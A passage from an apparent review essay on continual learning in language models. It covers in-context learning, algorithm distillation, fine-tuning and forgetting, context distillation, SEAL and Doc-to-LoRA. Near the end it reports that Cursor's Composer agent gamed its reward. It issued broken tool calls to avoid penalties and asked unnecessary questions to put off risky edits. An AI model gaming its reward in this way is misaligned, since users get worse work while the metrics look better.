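Another commenter asked whether the essay was only about models trained by imitation or also about those trained by reinforcement learning. Byrnes admitted he had been somewhat sloppy and separated several beliefs. He thinks language models are driven mainly by imitation, but the essay does not argue for this. It does defend the claim in its title and a stronger claim that no training process, including reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, can teach a fixed-weight model to learn in his sense. He also holds that a model can use a set of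 new, interrelated concepts fluently only if nearly all of them are already in its weights. Finally, he believes a closed system of models could not invent useful concepts and train them into its own weights, but he treats this as a separate matter. A system that keeps retraining itself has an update rule, so it is a real learning algorithm by his definition, whether or not it works. The essay is therefore not an argument against fine-tuning, and Byrnes also asks readers not to conclude from it that language models are dumb.

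### Learning steps inside a forward pass

Some learning can certainly happen in activations. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), von Oswald and colleagues showed that one layer of simplified attention can carry out a step of gradient descent, the downhill procedure that trains a network's weights. Take a rule that predicts y as w · x, with w starting at 0, and examples (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on. One step on the squared error gives

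w = η · Σ yᵢxᵢ

and the prediction for a new x is then η · Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x). An attention layer can compute the same sum directly. It compares the new x with each earlier xᵢ, multiplies each result by the yᵢ stored there, and adds everything up. Here w exists only in the activations.

More layers allow more steps. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η = 0.1, successive steps take w from 0 to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, approaching the correct value of 2. Von Oswald and colleagues also found that small transformers trained on such problems behaved much like gradient descent. Byrnes cites this work as evidence that in-context learning can imitate a small number of weight updates. However, the rule in these experiments is very simple, whereas a deep Q-network is a whole neural network that needs millions of updates.

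One commenter described the limit in terms of depth. Information in a standard transformer moves only upwards through the layers, so what layer 7 computes at one position is never available to layer 4 at a later one. A model with 80 layers, such as the Llama model in the memory calculation above, can therefore do only about 80 such steps in sequence in one forward pass, even with a million examples in its context. This does not prove that the model cannot reach the result of a longer process, because some processes have shortcuts. In the example above, w after n steps is 2 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ), which one can calculate without taking the steps. Nobody has proved that training a deep Q-network has no such shortcut, although finding one would be surprising.

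Models also get around the limit by writing. Each token they write goes back in at the first layer, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning can do a very long series of steps. A commenter argued that this makes continual learning plausible. A model could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation suited to itself, and build on it later. The stored keys and values would do much the same job as updated weights. Reinforcement learning could reward the model for writing useful explanations and for noticing when one had failed. The commenter agreed that current models are bad at this and that training them to do it might be very inefficient.

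Byrnes answered that the model's notes are no different from a textbook, because on every forward pass the model has to process them with the same weights and the same limited number of layers. If no textbook could explain eigenvectors to a newcomer in one pass, the model's own writing couldn't either. The commenter agreed that this would follow if no such textbook could exist, but doubted that premise. They therefore disagree about whether text can compress a new concept enough for a model to use it after only a few layers of processing. If it can, the remaining layers are free to build on the concept, and the next page can start from there. The model gets stuck after a few concepts if each one takes up most of the layers.

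Byrnes has no proof that a fixed-weight model cannot learn as people do, and he does not claim one. He grants that a language model with a scratchpad could emulate any computer, step by step, without understanding what the computer was doing. He also grants that a different kind of network, with an internal memory of a billion numbers that it revises as it reads, could in principle store another network's weights in that memory and update them. He strongly believes that training would never find such a solution and that it would be far too expensive to run, but he does not explain why.

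### Whether keeping notes is learning

Another commenter described an agent that saves a user's favourite colour in a database and looks it up when needed. Over the years the database could accumulate enough new knowledge to fill a thousand textbooks, and the commenter saw no reason to deny that such a system learns.

Byrnes replied with a thought experiment about Grog, an adult from 30,000 BC who has a database of a thousand modern textbooks and must design a cheaper lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Grog looks up a rule about the safe energy of a pulsed laser, but he doesn't know what a laser, a pulse or a nanosecond is. He would need years of study before the database was any use to him. A modern engineer who woke up in 2100 would be in the same position. Byrnes argues that looking things up does not increase the set of things that anybody understands, although people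 have plainly increased it over the last thousand years.

The commenter objected that textbooks explain how facts connect, and that language models, unlike Grog, already understand a great deal. Byrnes agreed that pretraining gives models a decent grasp of almost everything people have written down, so his argument allows that notes can still do a lot. The training data contains all the ideas needed to describe what Patel's video editors learn (pacing, tension, a dull answer), though a model would still have to notice the right things for itself. Byrnes has no opinion on whether people should call such a system a continual learner.

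### Algorithm distillation

One line of research seems to directly contradict the essay's title. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on records of other systems learning. The transformers then appeared to learn new tasks in context while their weights stayed fixed.

Researchers at DeepMind first ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm separately on many tasks and saved each complete history of observations, actions and rewards, from early poor play to later good play. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it, just as a language model is pretrained to predict the next token. Because the algorithm improves over the course of a history, a transformer that sees several attempts at a task can predict the next action well only if it accounts for that improvement.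 The transformer then played new tasks by itself, with its own attempts as context.

Most of the tasks required the agent to find something it couldn't see. In Dark Room, it moved around a 9 × 9 grid for 20 steps at a time and got a reward when it reached a hidden goal. In Dark Key-to-Door, it had to find a hidden key and then a hidden door. There were 81² = 6,561 combinations of key and door locations, and the training data included fewer than 2,000 of them. In a three-dimensional water maze, the agent used images to look for a hidden platform. Another task had it choose between ten slot machines, where the odd-numbered machines usually gave rewards in training but the even-numbered ones usually did in the test.

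The transformer improved over repeated attempts in all of these environments. Laskin and colleagues trained another transformer only on expert play, and it mostly failed to explore or improve, so training on the record of learning made a difference. Given examples of mediocre play in Dark Room, the main transformer improved to near-perfect play, while the expert-trained one stayed at about the level of the examples. The main transformer also learned in fewer attempts than its teacher, though its final performance was slightly worse.

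*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's In-context RL paper* gives a much simpler account of Dark Room. The goal stays in the same place across attempts, so a transformer can succeed with the rule "if a recent attempt ended in a reward, go back to that spot; otherwise wander". Expert records would not teach this rule, because every attempt in them succeeds and the reward therefore carries no information. The author strongly suspected that the transformers had learned something like this rule but did not test it.

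The tasks are small enough to make the suspicion credible. Picking out one combination of key and door from 6,561 takes about 13 bits of information. Near-optimal learning needed a context of two to four attempts, at most 200 moves in these grid rooms, and anything older had dropped out of the context. The transformer's behaviour meets an everyday definition of learning, but it includes nothing like the many layers of skills built on other skills that Byrnes has in mind. Laskin and colleagues name long tasks as the method's main limitation.

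Byrnes compares the faster progress to watching a friend take an hour and 20 attempts to beat a video game opponent, then using the friend's strategy to win in two attempts. The second player has learned how to beat that opponent, but his quick win doesn't show that he has learned how to learn. To test whether the copy has learned how to learn, Byrnes proposes ending the training records well before the teacher has finished improving and checking whether the copy improves beyond the highest level it saw. Laskin and colleagues trained their teachers until they had converged, so their main results cannot answer this question. *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's In-context RL paper* suggests another test, in which a transformer trained only on Dark Room would have to learn something really different, such as collecting keys to open boxes.

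Later work has extended the method without resolving this doubt. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) applied it to control problems in which actions are continuous quantities, such as forces. When a commenter cited this study, Byrnes replied that none of the four learning curves he had looked at showed the copy beating the play in its context. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (Ma, Zheng and Xiao, 2026) addressed the problem of long histories by using one transformer to compress older experience into a fixed-size memory and another to choose actions from this memory and the most recent moves. The system matched the original method's final performance with a much shorter context. This helps with the limitation that Laskin and colleagues named, but it is not evidence that the copy can outperform its teacher.

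A commenter also pointed to a system called OmniRL, which trains on randomly generated tasks and then adapts to standard test problems unlike any of them. If the commenter's description is accurate, the complaint that training and test tasks are nearly the same does not apply to OmniRL. But the commenter also said that OmniRL does not outperform decent agents trained directly on each problem.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) shows mathematically how to construct transformers that carry out learning procedures while interacting with an environment, then tests whether training finds such solutions. The paper trains transformers to copy three procedures: a Bayesian method of active learning, a rule for choosing between slot machines, and Q-learning with a table of values instead of a network. The trained transformers came much closer to these procedures than random transformers did, though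 random transformers are a weak baseline. In tests that ran longer than the training examples, the copy of Q-learning deteriorated more than the other two.

One would expect this difference from Byrnes's argument. The slot-machine rule needs only the number of times the agent has tried each machine and the total that machine has paid out, and attention can add these up in any order. In Q-learning, each update uses values that earlier updates produced, so the updates must happen in order. The tests used different tasks and lengths, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that copying gets harder the more each learning step builds on earlier ones.

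*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) claims to prove that transformers can improve their behaviour in this way. A proof that suitable weights exist would count against any claim of strict impossibility, but it would not by itself show that ordinary training finds those weights, or that the improvement continues for millions of steps. Byrnes says that in-context reinforcement learning has never been demonstrated in any sense that matters, and he calls the field a dumpster fire after reading three of its papers. That verdict is harsher than the evidence requires, since experiments do show fixed-weight models improving by trial and error on small tasks. It is still an open question whether they can discover a strategy that nobody showed them, which is his third mark.

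### Sutton and Sutskever

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, comes to a similar conclusion without any argument about transformers. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says that "continual learning" is an odd phrase, because people used to take it for granted that a mind learns all the time. "All learning is continual", he says, and it is "not a special phase". According to Sequoia Capital's summary, he and Javed, his former student, are building agents that never stop learning because the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's picture of it can only be approximate and has to be updated continuously. This is a good argument for updating that picture, but not necessarily the weights. A model could instead keep its picture of the world current in a long context, unless Byrnes is right about what contexts can hold.

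Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in a November 2025 interview that models generalise dramatically worse than people, which he considers a fundamental problem. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while another student does well after 100 hours and will probably have the better career. His criticism applies to learning in the weights as much as to learning in context. If he is right, letting a model's weights change after release would not be enough to make it learn as people do, because the training methods that change them would still generalise poorly.

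## The view that fine-tuning can carry experience into the weights

A third position combines parts of Amodei's and Byrnes's views. Its supporters think models already learn well within a session, but that this learning is of limited use as long as it disappears afterwards. They want to add a step that writes what the model has learned into the weights, and they expect training methods close to today's to provide it. Sutskever's complaint about poor generalisation is an obvious difficulty for this position.

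### Patel's case for returning to the weights

Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), objects that AI companies discard their best data. He estimates that 30 to 50 per cent of a laboratory's computing goes into running models for users, and none of it improves the model. Yet a model can learn how a particular organisation works, and which mistakes it tends to make there, only by being used. Patel compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who is given one classroom case study after another but is never allowed to take an internship.

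He does not think more training before release can replace this experience. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs tasks that are "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that a thousand copies of the model can attempt the same task in identical simulators. A model can practice adding a missing feature to a program this way, but not arguing a court case, because the verdict takes months and nobody can rerun the trial with one argument changed.

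A long context could hold such experience for a while, but Patel says that a cache cannot keep growing as the model learns from more users. By the memory calculation above, 500 days of one person's work might fit on a single rack. A million people's work would come to 15 trillion tokens, about as much text as the K2 Team used for pretraining. Even the smallest cache in the table, at 6,550 bytes a token, would need 98 petabytes to store those tokens, or about 7,000 racks of 14 TB each. So a context may be enough for one job, but it is not a practical way to combine what a model learns from a million people.

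Weights take up far less space per token than the cache does. Patel divides the 70 billion weights of Llama 3 70B, at 16 bits each, by the 15 trillion tokens of its training text and gets 0.075 bits per token. The same model's cache takes up 35 million times as much per token. With the smallest cache in the table, the ratio would still be about 700,000.

Patel thinks this compression helps people and models generalise. He points to people who can recall random tables of numbers years later but struggle with abstractions and metaphors, though this is only an analogy. Pretraining supports his view better, because a network too small to store its training text word for word has to find regularities in it. A few training steps on one week's work might not have the same effect.

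Learning in the weights would also let many copies of a model share what each has learned. Patel (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, reports researcher Beren Millidge's suggestion that agents could do jobs and then send what they learned to a central model, which would absorb it in batches. In an earlier passage that Zvi quotes, Patel said that such pooling could set off an intelligence explosion without further algorithmic progress. By December he expected a more gradual process. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot on the job, the next thousand less, and the millionth might see almost nothing new. He predicted that laboratories would release something they called continual learning in 2026, and that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years.

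His June essay describes how this might look at the end of 2027. An AI works alongside someone for a week, and the person then gives it a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs up, the base model distils what the AI learned that week.

Patel acknowledges that moving experience into the weights gives up the sample efficiency of in-context learning, because training needs far more examples. A person can learn a lot from a week in one office, but that week provides very little data for training a model. The Tab model in the programming editor Cursor does learn from its users, but it handles over 400 million requests a day and learns the same thing from all of them, which is what suggested edits people accept. He knows of no product that learns different things for different users.

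### Plain fine-tuning on new facts

The simplest way to store a session in the weights is to fine-tune the model on the transcript. Patel thinks this makes no sense as a training target, since nobody gets better at a job by memorising every word said there. Experiments with invented facts also show that a model may learn a sentence without learning much of what it implies.

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on statements about fictitious people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", each worded 30 ways. When the question followed the order of the training sentences, the largest GPT-3 model gave the exact answer 97 per cent of the time if the description came first and 50 per cent if the name came first. When the question reversed the order, accuracy was about zero, and the model assigned the correct name no higher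 a probability than a random name. They found the same pattern in facts learned during pretraining. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time.

This happens because training on "A is B" lowers the loss, −ln p, for the words of B when A comes before them, but doesn't reward the model for producing A after B. The problem is hard to see with famous facts because text from the web usually states them in both orders, but a fact about one company's suppliers may appear in only one.

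Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied how learning new facts affects what a model already knows. They tested which of a large set of factual questions a PaLM 2 model could answer, then fine-tuned copies of it on sets in which the share of unknown facts ranged from none to all. The copies learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As they learned them, they gave more false answers to questions about things the original model had known, and the increase was roughly linear in the number of unknown facts learned. Stopping training early avoided most of the damage, but by then the model had learned few of the new facts.

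Both studies used models that are now old, and neither shows that the same facts would have been more useful in the context. That comparison matters to anyone who wants to move learning from the context into the weights. Lampinen and colleagues found that in-context learning generalised better than fine-tuning on reversed descriptions of celebrities. They also built a hierarchy of categories and properties out of nonsense words, so that pretraining could not help, and asked for conclusions that required combining two statements. In-context learning again generalised better.

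This result is evidence against Patel's claim that compression aids generalisation, at least for plain fine-tuning. But adding the model's own inferences to the training data largely closed the gap, which suggests that ordinary training on a fact fails to store its consequences in the weights, even though the weights can hold them.

### Forgetting under supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

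Fine-tuning a model on new material can also make it lose what it learned earlier. Hou and colleagues cite a study in which domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all declined as fine-tuning continued. In that study, which covered models with 1 to 7 billion weights, larger models declined more. On TRACE, a benchmark that trains a model on one task after another, models also became worse at following instructions and behaving safely.

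Some forgetting is less serious than it looks. In one of the studies that Hou and colleagues describe, models kept the knowledge but stopped applying it to the old kind of task, and holding the bottom layers fixed largely prevented this. In another, researchers trained models of 405 million and 10 billion weights on large new bodies of text with almost no forgetting, by raising the learning rate again at the start and mixing in a small amount of the old text. Developers who keep their old data can therefore reduce forgetting considerably.

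The training method also affects how much old ability a model loses. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and tool use, once by supervised fine-tuning and once by reinforcement learning, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. For the same gain on the new task, the model lost much less of its old ability with reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same in Llama and Qwen models trained on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic.

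Both groups trace the difference to who writes the training examples. In reinforcement learning the model trains on its own attempts, which researchers call on-policy training. In supervised fine-tuning somebody else usually writes the answers. Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting depended on how far the trained model's outputs on the new task had moved from the original's. A common measure of such a distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two sets of probabilities p and q is

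KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p · ln(p / q)

Suppose a task has two correct answers. The model already gives answer A with probability 0.3 and answer B with probability 0.001, and is otherwise wrong. Reinforcement learning will mostly reward A, because the model hardly ever tries B. If training ends with all the probability on A, the divergence from the original model is ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2. If a human expert happened to write B in every example, supervised fine-tuning would move all the probability to B, for a divergence of ln(1/0.001), or about 6.9. Both models would score 100 per cent, but supervised fine-tuning would have changed the original model much more.

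Patel similarly says that reinforcement learning changes a model only as much as the outcome requires. This limits how well it can teach new facts. A model that has never heard of a company's main supplier will not guess the supplier's name even in thousands of attempts, so there is no success to reward. On-policy training protects old knowledge partly because it stays close to what the model can already do, and new facts are by definition further away.

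Sutton is more optimistic about forgetting. According to Sequoia Capital, he calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps resetting a few little-used units in a network as it trains. But the published tests of that algorithm mainly examined how networks get worse at learning new things after long training, rather than forgetting. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Lampinen argues that researchers concentrated on what turned out to be the wrong problems.

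### Context distillation

Context distillation tries to get around both difficulties by using the model with the context as a teacher for the same model without it. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, define the objective as follows. Let c be a context, x a question and y an answer, let θ be the original weights and θc the weights after training. Training then minimises the average over many questions of

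KL( pθ(y | x, c) ‖ pθc(y | x) )

The divergence takes the teacher's probabilities first and the student's second. In the ◊ example, the model might give "24" a probability of 0.9 with the rule in its prompt and 0.02 without it. If all other answers count as one alternative, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.02) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.98), or 3.2. Once the student gives "24" a probability of 0.8 without the rule, the divergence falls to 0.04.

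To distil a document, a developer has a model write questions about it, has a teacher model answer them with the document in view, and trains a student model on the questions and answers without the document. No person has to collect data. The answers also include what the teacher worked out from the document, so the student is trained on more than the text itself.

The choice of questions matters a great deal. Charakorn and colleagues tried the method on 100 items from SQuAD, a reading test, using a small open model from Google with about 2 billion weights. They scored the student relative to the same model with the passage in its context. When they distilled on the test question itself, the student reached 99 per cent in about nine seconds. With 20 generated questions it reached 51 per cent, and with 100 it reached 65 per cent, which took more than ten minutes for each passage. More questions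 would presumably have raised the score further. The weights can evidently hold the answer, but a developer who doesn't know what people will ask has to spend more time and computation to cover everything.

Patel favours an on-policy version. The student attempts a problem without the context. The teacher, which has the context, then computes its own probabilities for each next token in the student's answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every position. This method doesn't need an automatic check of the result, and a 500-token answer yields 500 comparisons, where reinforcement learning would give one score. If training compares the full lists of probabilities, it can teach the student the supplier's name even if the student never writes it, because the teacher assigns the name a high probability where it belongs.

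Patel notes that after the student makes a mistake, the rest of its answer continues in a way the teacher's never would, so the teacher's feedback on that part is of little use. He thinks having the teacher rewrite the answer from the mistake onward could fix this.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. The teacher was the model with an expert's demonstration in its context, and the student trained on its own attempts without the demonstration. The student learned both new skills and new facts better than with supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations, and forgot much less. A single model also learned several skills in sequence without losing the earlier ones. This is the best experimental support so far for the middle view, because it shows that what a model learns in context can move into its weights and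 stay there. However, learning a few skills in sequence is much less than learning on a job for six months.

### Self-edits

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write its own training examples, so that a person doesn't have to decide what they should contain. The system, SEAL, works in two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", which is a set of training examples, typically a list of the passage's implications. Software fine-tunes a LoRA adapter on these examples and tests the adapted model with questions about the passage, without showing it the passage. In the outer loop, the model writes several self-edits for each passage, and the software trains it to write more like those that led to better answers.

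A Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion weights, again tested on SQuAD passages, answered 32.7 per cent of the questions correctly before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the passage alone raised this only to 33.5 per cent. Adding implications written by the original model raised it to 39.7 per cent, and using implications from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, instead raised it to 46.3 per cent. After two rounds of the outer loop, fine-tuning on the small model's self-edits gave 47.0 per cent. So a model can learn to write better study material for itself without a stronger model to copy.

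Zweiger and colleagues also tried SEAL on a few simple puzzles from ARC, a test in which solvers work out the rule behind a set of coloured grids. Each self-edit specified how to vary the examples and which training settings to use. A model of 1 billion weights solved none of the puzzles in context, 20 per cent with self-edits before the outer loop, and 72.5 per cent after it. The team had picked puzzles that a model of this size could solve with the right training, so the figures show the effect of better self-edits, not a general ability to solve ARC.

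SEAL did not solve forgetting. As the model learned new passages, its answers about earlier ones got steadily worse. It was also slow, because testing a single self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds. The outer loop also needed questions with known answers for every passage. A workplace has no ready-made questions of this kind, though a model could perhaps write its own.

### A network that writes the adapter

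Charakorn and colleagues remove the training step for each new document. They train a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network, to predict the adapter that context distillation would have produced.

The target language model processes the document once, with its weights fixed. At each layer, the hypernetwork uses a fixed set of eight learned queries to extract information from the resulting activations. Each query produces one row of the LoRA matrix A and one column of B, so a document processed whole gives an adapter of the same size whatever its length. The software splits long documents into chunks and concatenates the chunks' adapters, so K chunks give an adapter of rank 8K.

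Training the hypernetwork uses the same divergence as before, except that the student's weights are θ + H(c), where H(c) is the adapter that the hypernetwork generates from the document c. Training averages the divergence over a very large number of documents and questions. This takes a lot of compute, but it happens only once. Afterwards, the hypernetwork can generate an adapter for a new document in less than a second.

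The table gives results on 2WikiMultihopQA, a test whose questions require combining facts from several places in long documents. A score of 1 means the model did as well as it did with the document in its context.

| Method | Relative score | Extra memory for the update | Time per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the test question itself | 0.90 | 7.8 GB | 40 s |
| Doc-to-LoRA, all layers at once | 0.86 | 11.5 GB | 0.2 s |
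| Doc-to-LoRA, one layer at a time | 0.84 | 3.8 GB | 0.6 s |
| Distillation on 25 generated questions | 0.75 | 59.9 GB | 465 s |
| Distillation on 5 generated questions | 0.70 | 79.4 GB | 73 s |

Charakorn and colleagues also trained a hypernetwork on texts of at most 256 tokens, each with a four-digit number hidden in it. The adapted model still recalled the number almost perfectly when the text was 40,000 tokens long, although the language model's own context window was only 8,000 tokens. In another experiment, they generated an adapter from the activations of a model that can process images. With this adapter, a text-only model picked the right one of ten labels for a photograph 75 per cent of the time.

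Doc-to-LoRA also handles recall better than reasoning. On the ordinary SQuAD questions, it reached about 82 per cent of the score the model gets with the passage in context. On DROP, which requires the model to count, compare or calculate using the passage, it reached about 66 per cent. Charakorn and colleagues also suspect that the adapter leads the model to treat every question as being about the document, which would be a problem for a model that had absorbed a thousand documents.

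In the tests, each document got its own adapter, and the longest real documents had 32,000 tokens, or four chunks. Because the rank grows with the number of chunks, Patel's complaint about a growing cache applies to these adapters too, though they are far smaller than the cache. The rank also has a limit. The weight tables that the adapter modifies have 2,304 numbers on their shorter side, so the rank of a change to them cannot exceed 2,304. At eight per chunk, the rank reaches that limit after 288 chunks, or about 2.3 million tokens. Beyond that point, new documents have to share directions in the table with old ones, which makes interference between them hard to avoid.

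### Byrnes's reply

A commenter on Byrnes's essay cited Doc-to-LoRA as a reason to doubt that language models are at an inherent disadvantage in continual learning. Byrnes called the ideas cool but said they were not "real" continual learning in his sense. Another suggestion was that a model could learn something in context and then train on it. Byrnes replied that the continual learning would then come from the code that gathers data and runs gradient descent in a loop, not from imitation learning.

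Byrnes's reply is correct as a defence of his title, and nobody who holds the middle view needs to dispute it. Patel does not care whether the transformer or the loop around it gets the credit. The reply does not settle whether such a loop would work. Byrnes deliberately set that question aside, although he has doubts about closed systems of models.

In the formula for context distillation, the divergence reaches zero when the student without the context behaves exactly like the teacher with it, so distillation by itself cannot take a student past its teacher. His doubt would come down to this limit. If a model does not understand linear algebra with the textbook in its context, distilling it will produce another model that doesn't understand linear algebra.

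But the loop can run more than once. Suppose a model can make sense of the first chapter in context and distils it into its weights. When it reads the second chapter, it no longer has to spend layers on working out what a matrix is, so it is a better teacher than it was in the first round. This would answer Byrnes's argument about the limited depth of a forward pass, provided that each chapter is within reach of a model that has absorbed the earlier ones, and that errors and forgetting do not build up faster than understanding. None of the studies described here tried this with a subject whose ideas build on one another for more than a few steps. SEAL's losses over a sequence of unrelated passages are discouraging, though the self-distillation results are more encouraging.

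Patel also suggests a way for the model to surpass its teacher, which he calls dreaming and considers much more speculative. The model would use a lot of computing power to build simulations of situations it had encountered at work, and practise in them. It could then discover something that was not in its context, much as an Atari agent does. The quality of the simulation would limit what it could learn, and the world is much harder to simulate than an Atari game.

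### Douglas's forecast and the systems in use

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Transformer pairs this with Amodei's remark from the previous August that Anthropic had some evidence the problem "is not as difficult as it seems". People outside Anthropic wondered what its researchers knew.

With less than three months of the year left, no large laboratory appears to have announced a solution. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, written in July 2026 or later, says that continual learning still consists of harnesses that store text files and insert them into the context at the right moment. It describes as a vision of the endgame a worker whose weights change every night. Douglas did not define "satisfying", so people may still disagree in January about whether the forecast came true. If the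 word means a general model that learns a particular job in its weights, the forecast has not yet come true.

Cursor already updates weights from use in a narrower form, by training Composer, its programming agent, on what people do with its work. Software turns their reactions into rewards, and Cursor can produce a new checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) every five hours. The company's reason resembles Patel's. It can simulate the computer on which Composer runs commands more easily than the person giving Composer instructions. Daily Dose of DS dates the announcement to March 2026.

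The reported gains are modest. According to the account on daily.dev, Composer 1.5's edits stayed in people's code 2.28 per cent more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent. The agent also learned to collect reward without doing better work. It issued broken tool calls, which avoided a negative score, and put off risky edits by asking unnecessary questions. An agent could exploit Patel's weekly thumbs up in the same way, and there would be much less data for detecting it.

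Composer also still fits what Patel describes with Cursor Tab. All its users contribute to one set of weights and one broad objective, and no customer gets a model that has learned how that customer's company works. Learning in the weights also doesn't pass automatically to a new model. Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on the same base model, Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. When a developer changes to a new base model, lessons from users carry over only if the developer has kept the data and trains the new model on it.

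Smaller companies are trying to sell something closer to what Patel describes. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Jessy Lin of the start-up Engram says that the bottleneck is now understanding new contexts, such as a particular job, rather than raw intelligence, and that her company wants to train these contexts deeply into the weights. Baseten (2026), which sells AI services, considers continual learning "essentially solved" for narrow tasks with a fixed format, such as extracting data from documents, but says that remembering takes more resources as the range of things a model has to remember grows. Both companies have a commercial interest in their claims, and the tasks Baseten considers solved are of the kind for which fine-tuning already worked.

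Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago, told Transformer that to learn like a person, a system would have to collect its own training data from arbitrary experiences and work out what problem it was trying to solve. Context distillation and SEAL partly meet the first requirement, but researchers still chose the documents and the test in both cases. Liu applied the same criticism to new architectures that update different parts of a network at different speeds.

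Laboratories also have reasons to keep weights fixed even if they know how to change them. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, the company's Gabe Goodhart says that static weights are how companies build trust, because a system that worked yesterday should work today. A model that kept learning could behave differently for different users. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos that earlier safety tests might no longer be valid for a model that learns after release. Similarly, scychan (2025) says in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single base model that does not change. A developer that produced a checkpoint every five hours would have nearly five new models to test each day.

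## Whether models learn new ideas from their context

Context distillation and long contexts both depend on whether a model can learn new ideas from its context, or whether the context only brings out ideas the model learned in pretraining.

It is hard to settle whether models learn new ideas from their context. If a prompt defines the invented operation a ◊ b as "multiply a by b, then add a" and the model correctly answers that 6 ◊ 3 is 24, it has learned a rule that was in no textbook. But the rule consists of multiplication and addition, which were common in the pretraining data, so perhaps the model only used the prompt to select a combination of operations learned in pretraining.

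The ideas in a model's context can be more or less new to it. A few translated sentences may only cue a model to translate into French, which it did often in training. To apply the rule for ◊, it has to combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Learning from Byrnes's linear algebra textbook requires more than either task, because the book's new ideas build on one another. Success with ◊ therefore doesn't refute his prediction that a model would fail with the textbook.

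### In-context learning as selection

Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave the best-known argument that prompts only select. Every document in a pretraining corpus has a hidden subject and style, which they call its concept. A model predicts the next word better if it works out the concept from the words so far, and the examples in a prompt provide the same kind of clue. Roughly,

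p(answer | question, prompt) = Σ p(answer | question, c) · p(c | prompt)

where the sum runs over the concepts c that the model learned in pretraining. The prompt changes only the second factor, the probability of each concept. What the model would answer under each concept stays fixed in the weights.

Suppose a model gives three possible readings of an unknown symbol, ◊, these probabilities: 50 per cent for addition, 49 per cent for multiplication, and 1 per cent for "multiply, then add the first number". Under each reading, the answer it predicts appears 95 per cent of the time and any particular wrong answer 0.1 per cent of the time. Only the last reading predicts 2 ◊ 5 = 12, so this example raises its probability from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent. A second example, 4 ◊ 1 = 8, raises it above 99.9 per cent. The model appears to learn ◊ from two examples, but it already had the correct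 reading, and no number of examples would have produced that reading if it had been missing.

Xie and colleagues trained small networks on artificial text with hidden concepts. The networks could use prompts whose concept had occurred in pretraining but failed when the concept was new.

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) found something similar in real language models. Twelve models, including GPT-3, were given examples with random labels, so a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". Their accuracy on new questions barely fell. Accuracy depended more on whether the examples showed which labels were possible, what kind of text to expect and how to format the answer. The models evidently already knew how to judge a review and used the examples to recognise the task.

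Later experiments narrowed that conclusion. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2023) reversed all the labels instead of randomising them. Small models kept answering by the labels' ordinary meaning, but the largest ones followed the reversal, so they must have learned the relation between text and label from the examples. Still, reversing a familiar judgement requires learning little that is new.

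Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) showed in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* that training can determine whether a network picks from tasks it already knows or learns a new one from its context. They trained transformers on problems of the form y = w · x, with a different w for each task. After training on a small set of tasks, a network treated every new problem as if its w came from that set. With enough different tasks in training, it began to solve problems with values of w that it had not been trained on.

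Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Context and Diversity Matter*, extended this analysis to networks that predict what an environment will do next. In what they call environment recognition, the network uses the context to work out which of its training environments it is in. In environment learning, it builds its predictions from the context without relying on stored environments. They proved that the error of recognition in a new environment is at most a term for misidentification, which longer contexts can reduce, plus the distance between the new environment and the closest match that the network has stored. No amount of context removes that distance from the bound. For environment learning, the error is at most

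√(2 · |O| · |S| · |A| · ln(4|O|/δ)) / √T

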